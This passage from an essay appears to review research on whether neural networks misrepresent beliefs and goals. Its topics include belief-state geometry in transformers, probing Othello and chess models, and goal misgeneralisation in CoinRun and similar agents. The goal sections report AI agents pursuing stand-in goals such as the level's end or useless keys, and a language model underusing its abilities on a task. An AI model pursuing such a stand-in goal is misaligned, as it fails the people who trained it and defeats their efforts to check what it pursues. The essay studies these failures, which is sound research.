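After allowing for another possible switch, the observer assigns a probability of about 0.70 to the next symbol being "a". In general, this probability is 0.26 + 0.48 × (belief in A). Any other belief, used in the same way, would give a different prediction and a higher expected loss, so in this case the standard for predictions is also a standard for beliefs.

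After two "a" symbols, the state is still B about one time in twelve. A probability of 0.92 is not strictly true or false, but we can call a belief false when it favours the wrong state. The observer's belief is therefore false when the state is B, even though nobody could have done better with the same evidence. A network that has the meanings of the symbols reversed would treat "a" as evidence for B. After two "a" symbols it would give A a probability of 0.08, and its belief would be true whenever the state was B. The table shows the expected loss on the next symbol for the four combinations of belief and state.

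| | State is A | State is B | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A of 0.92 | True and well formed (0.58) | False but well formed (0.99) | 0.61 |
| Belief in A of 0.08 | False and badly formed (0.99) | True but badly formed (0.58) | 0.95 |

When the hidden state is B, the backwards network predicts better than the ideal observer. Training still doesn't favour the backwards network, because training averages over many occasions and A is much more common after two "a" symbols. The training objective therefore gives a standard for how a belief is formed, while the hidden state determines whether the belief is true. A misrepresentation, in the sense used so far, is a false belief, however well the network formed it. But someone who wants to repair a network needs to know whether a false belief was badly formed. Even an ideal observer makes some errors by chance, and further training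 on the same task can't remove them.

### Ideal beliefs in trained networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers. Their first hidden process, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols. A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal observer's beliefs after every possible sequence form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

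Researchers trained a network to predict the next symbol and recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer for every possible input. They then fitted a linear map from these numbers to the ideal beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal of the ideal beliefs, although the network had seen only symbols during training.

Several controls count against the possibility that the fit, with 64 numbers to work with, was flexible enough to produce the pattern by itself. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different inputs lead to different activations even in an untrained transformer, so the information was present from the start, and training put it into a form that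 a linear map can extract.

The second process in the experiment emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. If the network kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol, it would lose the first bit's value.

Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). However, the beliefs were spread across the layers, and no single layer contained them all. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly in its activations. The loss therefore does not require a linear representation,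 even though training happened to produce one.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) measured how close a network's predictions can come to the ideal. In one task, each input has its own secret output, and the network sees some of the pairs before it predicts another. If 16 outputs remain possible, for example, the ideal observer's uncertainty is exactly 4 bits. On 2,000 new pairings, the uncertainty in a small transformer's predictions differed from the ideal by an average of only 0.003 bits.

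A network can end with ideal beliefs without having them at every stage. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention, the first stage of such a layer, gathers information from all earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't update a belief one symbol at a time. They found that attention starts from the belief an observer would have without evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol, with smaller corrections for more distant symbols.

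In the two-state example, this rule would start at 0.5 and add 0.30 for the latest "a" and 0.24 for the one before, giving 1.04, which is too large to be a probability. In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the ideal one, and the next stage of the layer turned it into a close match.

The consumer of the state after attention is the next stage, which needs a state it can convert into a good belief. The state after attention meets this need, so it would be odd to call it a mistake every time it differs from the ideal belief. The ideal observer's belief is therefore a reasonable standard for a state that guides the prediction directly, but not for every intermediate result.

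Training also affects which departures from the ideal are likely. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own symbol. A belief about all five processes together needs 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10 in total and lose no information if the processes are independent. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained networks' activations, even when the networks had room for the larger belief.

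The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, so that keeping separate beliefs about each process did lose information. The networks' activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they expanded again as further training lowered the loss. For part of its training, such a network has beliefs that are badly formed in a predictable way, because it treats connected processes as independent. Someone who examined only the activations might conclude that it was accurately tracking some other property.

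### Closer to natural language

These hidden processes are tiny compared with whatever produces ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) made the text more realistic while keeping a known hidden state. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents, and at every word or word fragment Jerpelea pushed its activations slightly in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea could compute how each direction changed the writing model's probabilities, and from that the ideal observer's belief. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

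The ideal observer's best guess about the active direction was right 76.2% of the time, so almost a quarter of its guesses were false but well formed. A linear probe on the best layer of the new model was right 57.7% of the time, and the probe's output matched the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A researcher who counted every wrong guess as a fault in the network would have found a fault rate of 42%, more than half of which even the ideal observer could not have avoided.

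The remaining gap of 18.5 percentage points is harder to interpret, because the model may have formed its beliefs badly or the probe may have missed part of what the model represented. The comparison is also demanding, since the ideal observer knew the writer's probabilities while the model had to learn everything from a limited amount of text. An ideal observer that had read only the same documents would be a fairer measure of how well training worked, but nobody knows how to compute its beliefs.

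Jerpelea also trained a model on text in which the active direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. This model's R² on the original documents was 0.41. Most of the match therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from having learned how directions follow each other. The two models performed alike before the first change of direction, when knowing the ring could not help, which supports this interpretation.

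Other work tests pretrained language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) prompts them with whole numbers drawn from a known distribution. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses symbols generated by hidden processes like those above. It found that a probe could read the ideal belief from the activations, and that replacing the relevant activations changed the models' predictions accordingly. In one small model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe also read the belief well, but even replacing all the activations at the chosen location did not change the output as it should have.

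The same gap can appear between the layers of a single model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) inserted a chosen belief into a model that makes recommendations. The recommendation tended to change when the new belief implied a different one. This effect was strongest around layers 15 to 22, while inserting a random vector had almost no effect. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer steered the recommendation.

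### What the loss leaves open

The loss scores a network's predictions, and many different internal states can produce the same prediction. Suppose the network that treats "a" as evidence for B also has a later part that reads the resulting belief backwards. The two reversals cancel, and the expected loss is the ideal 0.61. The state that looked badly formed is then a well-formed belief in a reversed code. Another network could store the logarithm of the odds, 2.43, instead of the probability, 0.92, or keep a list of past symbols and compute the prediction at the end. The loss doesn't show how a state's consumer uses it, so a researcher has to find that out by other means before calling the state worse than the ideal.

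The loss also doesn't determine what a belief is about. As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. If someone splits state A into A1 and A2, which behave identically, the symbols stay the same and no belief about which one is active leads to better predictions than another. Shai and colleagues use the smallest process that could produce the data, which has no such duplicates. This is a sensible choice for studying prediction. But if the machine that produced the data does have an A1 and an A2, the objective gives no standard for a belief about which is active, just as it gave none for choosing between a horse and a horse-shaped outline.

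For natural text, the ideal is unknown. In the artificial case, the entropy is known to be 0.61, so a network with a loss of 0.70 is 0.09 away from the best prediction. If a language model's average loss is 2.0, the entropy might be 1.9 and the divergence 0.1, or 1.5 and 0.5. Counting the continuations of each passage doesn't help, because most long passages occur only once. A better model can show that the entropy is lower than people thought, but not how much lower it could be. Shai and colleagues add that the ideal belief for natural language would need more dimensions than a network's activations have, so a network could at best represent a compressed version of it.

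### Testing for a mistaken state

A researcher can still look for mistaken states without knowing the ideal prediction, provided that the inputs have known labels. Harding proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property, and a test for each:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. This holds if a probe predicts the property well on new inputs.
2. Use: the system uses that information for its task. The researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property. If the system uses the information, its output should get worse.
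3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. The researcher takes an input on which the system fails and changes the activations so that probes move towards the true label. If the state was mistaken, the output should improve.

Both interventions have to leave the activations' information about other properties roughly unchanged. The output must also change in a way that fits the property. If a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%, removing the information about singular and plural should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model switches to "was" instead, it may do worse at its task, but this is no evidence that it used the information. For the misread sentence about waltzes, the third test is to move the activations for "waltzes" towards "noun" and check whether the model becomes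 more likely to accept the sentence.

Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes to stand in for those layers. The interventions should work on every successful probe of a plausible kind, such as every simple linear probe, because the later layers might use information that a single probe missed. In practice, a researcher can train only several probes and check only some other properties. If no intervention can change one property without changing another, Harding allows that there may be no fact of the matter about which one the activations represent.

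A badly chosen probe can spoil these tests. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) returned to the Mess3 network from 2024, whose belief directions Shai and colleagues had not tested by intervention. The correct prediction for any Mess3 belief is known, so researchers can check whether changing the belief along a probe's directions produces that prediction. The paper concludes that probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions, tend to find directions that fail this check.

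Harding's third test checks for false states, whether or not they were well formed. In the two-state example, suppose the state is B but the network has the ideal belief of 0.92 in A. Changing this belief to certainty about B lowers the expected loss on the next symbol from 0.99 to 0.57, so the test correctly finds a misrepresentation. To find badly formed states, a researcher could instead move each belief towards the ideal observer's belief and average the effect over many inputs. An ideal network would not improve, while the backwards network's loss after two "a" symbols would fall from 0.95 to 0.61. Together, the two tests would separate the four cases in the table, though the ideal-observer test works only where someone can compute the ideal belief.

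### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use all three of Harding's criteria to define what it means for activations to represent something. But Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues for dropping the third. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

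Harding included misrepresentation because correct representations should help to explain a system's successes, and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman uses a map of Toronto to argue that accuracy alone explains neither, since the result also depends on how someone uses the map. Two drivers can have the same accurate map, and the one who holds it upside down will get lost as reliably as the other arrives. And if a map shows only the highways correctly, a driver who keeps to them will do as well as one with a perfect map. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that cannot be false.

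The map examples show that an error needn't cause a failure. Harding accepts this, since she says only that incorrect representations typically make performance worse. But the criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, and the map with the wrong side streets meets it. We can't describe what is unusual about that map without saying that it misrepresents the streets. The example of knowledge isn't decisive either, because a belief that counts as knowledge could have been false in other circumstances.

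Yetman is right that a researcher can recognise a map without first finding an error in it. The other conditions may be enough to decide whether a network has any representation of a board, a city or a part of speech, but they don't determine which of several correlated features a state represents. A state that carries exploitable information about horses also carries it about "horses or cows at night", and it can support robust behaviour related to either. A researcher needs a further standard to tell whether the state is wrong about a particular cow, and Harding gets hers by stipulating the task and the labels.

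### Wrong boards and illegal moves

Othello suits these tests well. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), found that after training on artificial games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

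In the artificial games, the program chose each move at random from the legal ones, so the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains. With ten legal moves, the lowest possible expected loss is the logarithm of 10, about 2.30. A network that adds one illegal move and gives all eleven the same probability has an expected loss of about 2.40. Training therefore penalizes errors about the board whenever they change the set of predicted moves.

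In Othello, unlike in the two-state process, the moves so far determine the board, so an ideal observer who has seen them all is always certain and always right. Any false belief the network has about the board, such as representing a white disc as black, therefore comes from processing the moves incorrectly.

The first probes of Othello-GPT's activations misidentified a square's contents only 1.7% of the time. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that the network might still represent only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from it. The earlier finding that edits to the internal board change the predicted moves counts against this. Each edit also deliberately created a misrepresentation, because the edited board no longer matched the written moves. The edits had the effect one would expect if the later layers use the state as a representation of the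 board.

The network's natural errors may not come from misrepresenting the board, because a probe can read the board almost perfectly from a network whose predictions depend partly on something else. Networks trained on championship games are less reliable than those trained on artificial ones, and 5.17% of their top predictions were illegal in the 2022 study. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later finding by Vafa and colleagues that such a network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produces become invalid.

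Cao and colleagues studied a network trained on artificial games. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low but reached 7.1% near the end. They also tried to detect illegal moves from how much the network's activations changed between one turn and the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many candidate features. The activations therefore carry some sign that a rule has been broken, but they didn't test whether an incorrect internal representation of the board had caused the network to predict an illegal move.

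The closest test of that question comes from chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on written chess games and gave each a linear probe for the board. The models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. The models then played against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. One opponent chose whichever move made the probed board least accurate. If wrong boards cause illegal moves, this strategy should have worked well.

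It was not. Against a model trained to predict moves in 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal reply in 54% of games. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67%, and one that looked ahead for the most likely illegal reply succeeded in 97%. Only 14% of the illegal replies that the first opponent provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read. A model that followed that board perfectly would not have made the other 86%. Across all 24 models, the share that would have been legal on the probed board ranged from 2% to 58%, and was highest in models trained on only 500,000 games.

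Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little causal connection with most of the models' predictions. That seems right for the boards they probed, but those boards came from the last layer, where the model may already have chosen its move. The recommendation model shows that this is possible, since its upper layers still contained a readable belief that no longer affected the answer. An earlier layer of a chess model might have contained a wrong board that did cause errors in later layers.

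Harding's third test could settle this for Othello-GPT. A researcher would collect positions in which the model predicts an illegal move, replace the board represented in its middle layers with the true one, and see whether the illegal move becomes less probable. If it does, the represented board was wrong and caused the error. If the board was already correct, or correcting it changes nothing, the error comes from how the later layers choose a move.

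## Purpose and goal: what a system was trained for and what it pursues

When a system acts, its errors can also come from the goal it pursues. An agent that misses the intended target may be wrong about where the target is, or it may be heading for something else.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it. The levels varied a great deal, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

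Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It happens when a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but seems to use them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that died at the first obstacle would also miss the coin, but that would be a failure of ability.

### Four things that can come apart

| | For the coin agent | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
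| Intended purpose | Collecting the coin | Ask the people who built it |
| Training objective | A reward of 10 for touching the coin | Read the program that gives the reward |
| Selected function | Disputed: reaching the coin, or moving right | Work out why training strengthened the parts responsible |
| Goal | Apparently the right-hand end of the level | Change the circumstances and see which outcome stays the same |

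The intended purpose and the training objective agree in this example, and Langosco and colleagues call both the "intended objective". The two would differ if a programmer had mistakenly rewarded touching the wall. An agent that ran to the wall would then score well but fail to do what the programmer intended. Langosco and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, because the coin agent scores badly even on the reward it was trained on.

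The selected function is harder to determine because, in training, every successful run to the right ended at both the wall and the coin, so all the behavior that training strengthened led to both. Claiming that the agent has a goal also requires a definition of "goal".

### Three ways to define goal-directedness

Nicholas Shea's theory of content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is based on outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes meets it to a minimal degree. A process such as learning must also have stabilised the behaviour. For the coin agent, reaching the end of the level clearly qualifies. Collecting the coin was just as robust across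 the training levels, so whether it also qualifies depends on whether the relevant range of conditions includes levels with a moved coin.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a goal predicts what a system does. They follow Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us to predict its behaviour. A utility function expresses the goal by giving each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The measure then takes three steps:

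1. For each level of success at the goal, find the most random behaviour that has this level of success. The results range from aimless wandering to perfect pursuit.
2. Choose the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random.

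Suppose the coin agent goes right at 90% of forks. In training, the coin and the end of the level both lie to the right, so its goal-directedness is 0.37 both for getting the coin and for reaching the end. If someone moves the coin to the left at half the forks, its goal-directedness for reaching the end is still 0.37, but for getting the coin it falls to 0, because the agent now goes towards the coin only half the time.

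A narrower goal can score higher on the measure than the actual reward, even when the system behaves optimally for that reward. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area of a small grid from one square to four and calculated the best behaviour for each version. Goal-directedness towards the actual reward fell as the area grew, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. Goal-directedness towards the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the best route always led to the nearest rewarded squares, as if only those mattered.

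The researcher also has to choose which outcomes to consider. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation perfectly fits the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

Both definitions can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a given goal:

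goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that a model measures well enough to build towers of 17 cm, and that it actually builds towers of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it achieves 1.5 cm of the 2 cm improvement it is capable of. To estimate ability, the researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block. The models, all from early 2025 or before, took far fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

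Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition covers only goals stated in the prompt. It is also awkward to apply to the coin agent, which may never have learned to tell a coin from the scenery. If it did learn, its goal-directedness towards the coin seems low, because it can clearly cross a level with a coin in it. If it didn't, ignoring coins is the best it can do, and its goal-directedness could be high.

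### What behaviour cannot settle

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for the mouse to pursue cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that their measure gives every mouse in that maze a 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible value in that maze, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

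These cases seem to show only that some mazes are bad tests. A system may be pursuing one goal rather than another even when its behaviour in a particular maze can't show which.

Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these descriptions can be made more specific without limit. The horse and the horse-shaped outline raised the same problem. A further experiment can distinguish any two of the descriptions, but there will always be another pair. This limits how precisely anyone can state a goal, but whether the coin agent runs to the end of the level or to the coin is still a matter of fact.

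Adding a second mouse makes behavior even harder to predict. If the two compete, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To predict it, a researcher has to model what it expects of the other mouse, which depends on what the other expects of it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is an obstacle to predicting AI systems that work among people and other AI systems.

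Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved how much an observer can infer even under generous assumptions. Their agent always chooses what it expects to be best, and it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit everything observed in training:

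| Expected success with blood pressure fixed | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| The other set | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen only the training environment can't tell which set the system has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases the observer can rule out some choices, especially if the new condition was common in training. But if the observer knows that something about the environment will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

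All of this assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has adopted a stand-in for its goal, such as its own notion of a patient's health in place of the measured one. If nothing is known about how the two are related, an observer cannot infer from past behaviour what the system will prefer in new circumstances, but if they usually agree, some weak conclusions are possible.

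The proof applies to observers who only watch the agent. Bellot and colleagues also show that knowing the outcomes of the agent's actions in several environments narrows the possibilities, which is a good reason to move the coin. But in the medical example the system's goal was fixed and its beliefs were unknown, so a surprising choice in a new environment could come from its goal or its beliefs.

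### Creatures that climb hills to see red

A mouse might learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard think the mouse can still be directed towards cheese, because its surroundings partly determine its goal. The philosopher Paul Pietroski tested this kind of idea in 1992 with an invented species, the kimu.

The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the rising sun or some red flowers. At dawn, predators called snorf hunt in the valley. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

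Millikan's theory implies that the kimu don't represent red at all:

1. A state represents the condition that explains how acting on it helped the creature's ancestors.
2. Climbing helped the ancestors because there were no snorf on the hill. Seeing red did nothing for them.
3. So state B represents that a place is free of snorf.

Millikan accepts this conclusion. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it. On her view, if it had to, a tortoise could never think that there was food in some direction, because nutrition is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that the wish to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than the wish to see red.

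Pietroski thinks that the kimu want to see red, and his argument can be put like this:

1. What a creature wants should fit what it would do in other circumstances.
2. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. A kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of its face.
3. So the kimu want to see red, and have no thoughts about snorf.

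Neander's theory also gives state B the content "red", because the mechanism was selected for responding to red things and has never been sensitive to snorf.

Millikan can account for the flag by saying that the kimu mistake it for the sign of a safe place. But she has to add this mistake every time, and the kimu can never discover it, because they can't recognise the animals they are supposed to be avoiding. Pietroski's description predicts the walk to the flag without adding a mistake. It also leaves the evolutionary explanation intact, since the habit of climbing can have been selected because it helped the kimu avoid snorf, even if avoiding snorf is not their goal. As for Price's point, wanting to see red seems reason enough to climb a hill.

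The tortoise may differ from the kimu. If it stopped returning to leaves that failed to nourish it, its behaviour would depend on nutrition as well as on how the leaves look. A kimu that met a snorf on a hilltop full of red flowers would not change its behaviour in this way.

### Does the agent want the coin?

David Papineau's theory starts from desires. It takes a desire's content to be the effect for which evolution or the individual's own learning favoured the desire. In the case of learning, that effect is whatever rewarded the individual. The theory then takes a belief's content to be, roughly, the condition under which acting on the belief would satisfy the desire. For example, if someone who wants food looks in the fridge, the belief behind this action is that there is food in the fridge.

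The two kinds of selection can give different answers for the kimu. If evolution built in the desire that sends them uphill, it is a desire to avoid snorf. If each kimu learns to climb because it enjoys the view, it is a desire to see red. The coin agent has a simpler history, because only training with a reward shaped it:

1. A desire is for the effect that explains why selection favoured it.
2. Training favoured running right because it led to the coin. The wall never earned any reward.
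3. The agent has an internal state that works like a desire, in combination with other states that work like beliefs.
4. So the agent wants the coin.

On this reading, the state that guides the agent to the right has the content "the coin is at the right-hand end". That content was true on every training level but is false once someone moves the coin. The agent has the goal its makers intended but acts badly because it misrepresents where the coin is.

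The behavioural reading has different premises:

1. A system's goal is the outcome it steers towards across varied circumstances, including new ones.
2. On levels it has never seen, the agent gets past the obstacles to the end, whether or not the coin is there, and usually ignores coins placed elsewhere.
3. So its goal is to reach the end of the level.

Each argument has a weak premise. The behavioural reading counts the agent's behaviour in the new levels as evidence of what it had been pursuing all along, which Papineau would deny. Papineau's theory faces the problem raised by the antelopes' haemoglobin, since evolution favoured the desire for food for a whole chain of effects, from eating to survival. Papineau picks out the most immediate effect that a functional analysis attributes to the desire when it treats the desire as an unanalysed part, but philosophers dispute whether this leaves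 only one effect. For the coin agent, someone could argue that the most immediate effect is moving right.

Critics also point to desires that cannot bring about their own satisfaction, such as the desire for sunny weather. Papineau can reply that people build such desires out of concepts that got their content in simpler desires. That reply doesn't help with the coin agent, because it is unclear whether the agent has any beliefs or desires at all. It is a feed-forward network that turns the pixels on the screen into a choice of action.

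Moving the coin can't distinguish between the two readings, since the agent would run past it on either one. A better way to test for the false belief would be to search the network for a state that encodes the coin's position separately from anything about the end of the level, and then change it from "right" to "left". If the agent turned round, it would be reasonable to say that it wanted the coin and had been mistaken about where it was. If there were no such state, or if changing it made no difference, the supposed belief would not explain the agent's behaviour.

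The closest evidence favours the behavioural reading. The training method used two networks, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because the actor and the critic had learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

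The agent may not be completely indifferent to coins. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed them a little less often than an agent that couldn't see them would have. In a later experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin on 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. As the high baseline shows, an agent running to the end of a level often bumps into the coin on the way, so its success rate alone is weak evidence of its goal.

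Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go to the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. As with the picture of a cow at night, a few examples that separate two outcomes can change what training produces. The two readings then agree, because the outcome that explains the reward is also the one the agent steers towards.

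### Four ways to fail to represent a purpose

"The agent has the wrong goal" could describe several different internal states. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the network or its surroundings and observing what happens.

| Failure | What is inside | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the purpose inaccurately | A state that is supposed to track what earns reward, and gets it wrong | Correcting the state improves the behaviour |
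| Representing it accurately without acting on it | An accurate state that has no effect on the choice of action | A probe can read the state, but changing it does nothing |
| Pursuing a stand-in | States for another outcome that went with the reward in training | The system finds new routes to the stand-in when the reward is elsewhere |
| Representing no goal | Habits, with no state for any outcome | The system gets stuck when a habit stops working |

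The coin agent's critic is a clear case of inaccurate representation. It was trained to predict reward, so the training objective provides a standard for judging its predictions. It fails that standard when it predicts a high reward at the end of a level where there is no coin to collect.

Language models have no such obvious component. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, examined whether the feedback implicit in a model's activations matches the feedback it was fine-tuned on. In one task, they rewarded small models for writing film reviews with positive words, using a list in which people had rated each word from −4 to +4. If the list rates "precious" as positive but a probe of the fine-tuned model's activations predicts a negative rating, the model has learned the feedback wrongly.

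Marks and colleagues obtained ratings from the activations by comparing sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They took the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the implicit reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implicit penalty for "awful". They trained a probe to predict these numbers and compared its predictions with the real ratings.

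This method can't fully answer the question. The researchers introduced the minus sign when they sorted the words, so the difference between reward and penalty did not come from the model. The distances show how differently the model processes two words, which may have little to do with feedback. "Awful" and "okay" would presumably also be far apart in a model that had never received feedback.

More recent work has tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would go on to answer a question correctly. The probes needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they called "value neurons". They then took a model trained with rewards for correct answers and set the top 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time. Its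 accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Accuracy hardly changed when they set the same number of random neurons to zero. They also tested recall of facts, for one layer only, and the model did about as well as before.

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may just have unusually large activations, in which case disrupting them would do damage whether or not they track value. Even if the result holds, these neurons track how well an attempt is going. They could misrepresent that, for instance when a model starts out confident and then fails, without the model misrepresenting what it is supposed to achieve. To test for a mistaken purpose, researchers would need questions on which the reward and the truth differ. For example, they could fine-tune a model on ratings from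 people who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and see whether its value neurons respond more to "Sydney" or to "Canberra".

The block-building experiment contains a possible example of accurate representation without action. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. It had apparently worked out what the task required, although a model's writing is only indirect evidence of its internal states. The model may also have had a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have fine-tuned such models to give short answers, which would discourage repeated measuring. In that case, the model was acting on another purpose that people had given it.

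The best evidence is for systems that pursue a stand-in for the goal they were trained on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They trained another to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They rewarded a third for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys that it could never use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a language model agent, which picked up a useless key in 17% of trials.

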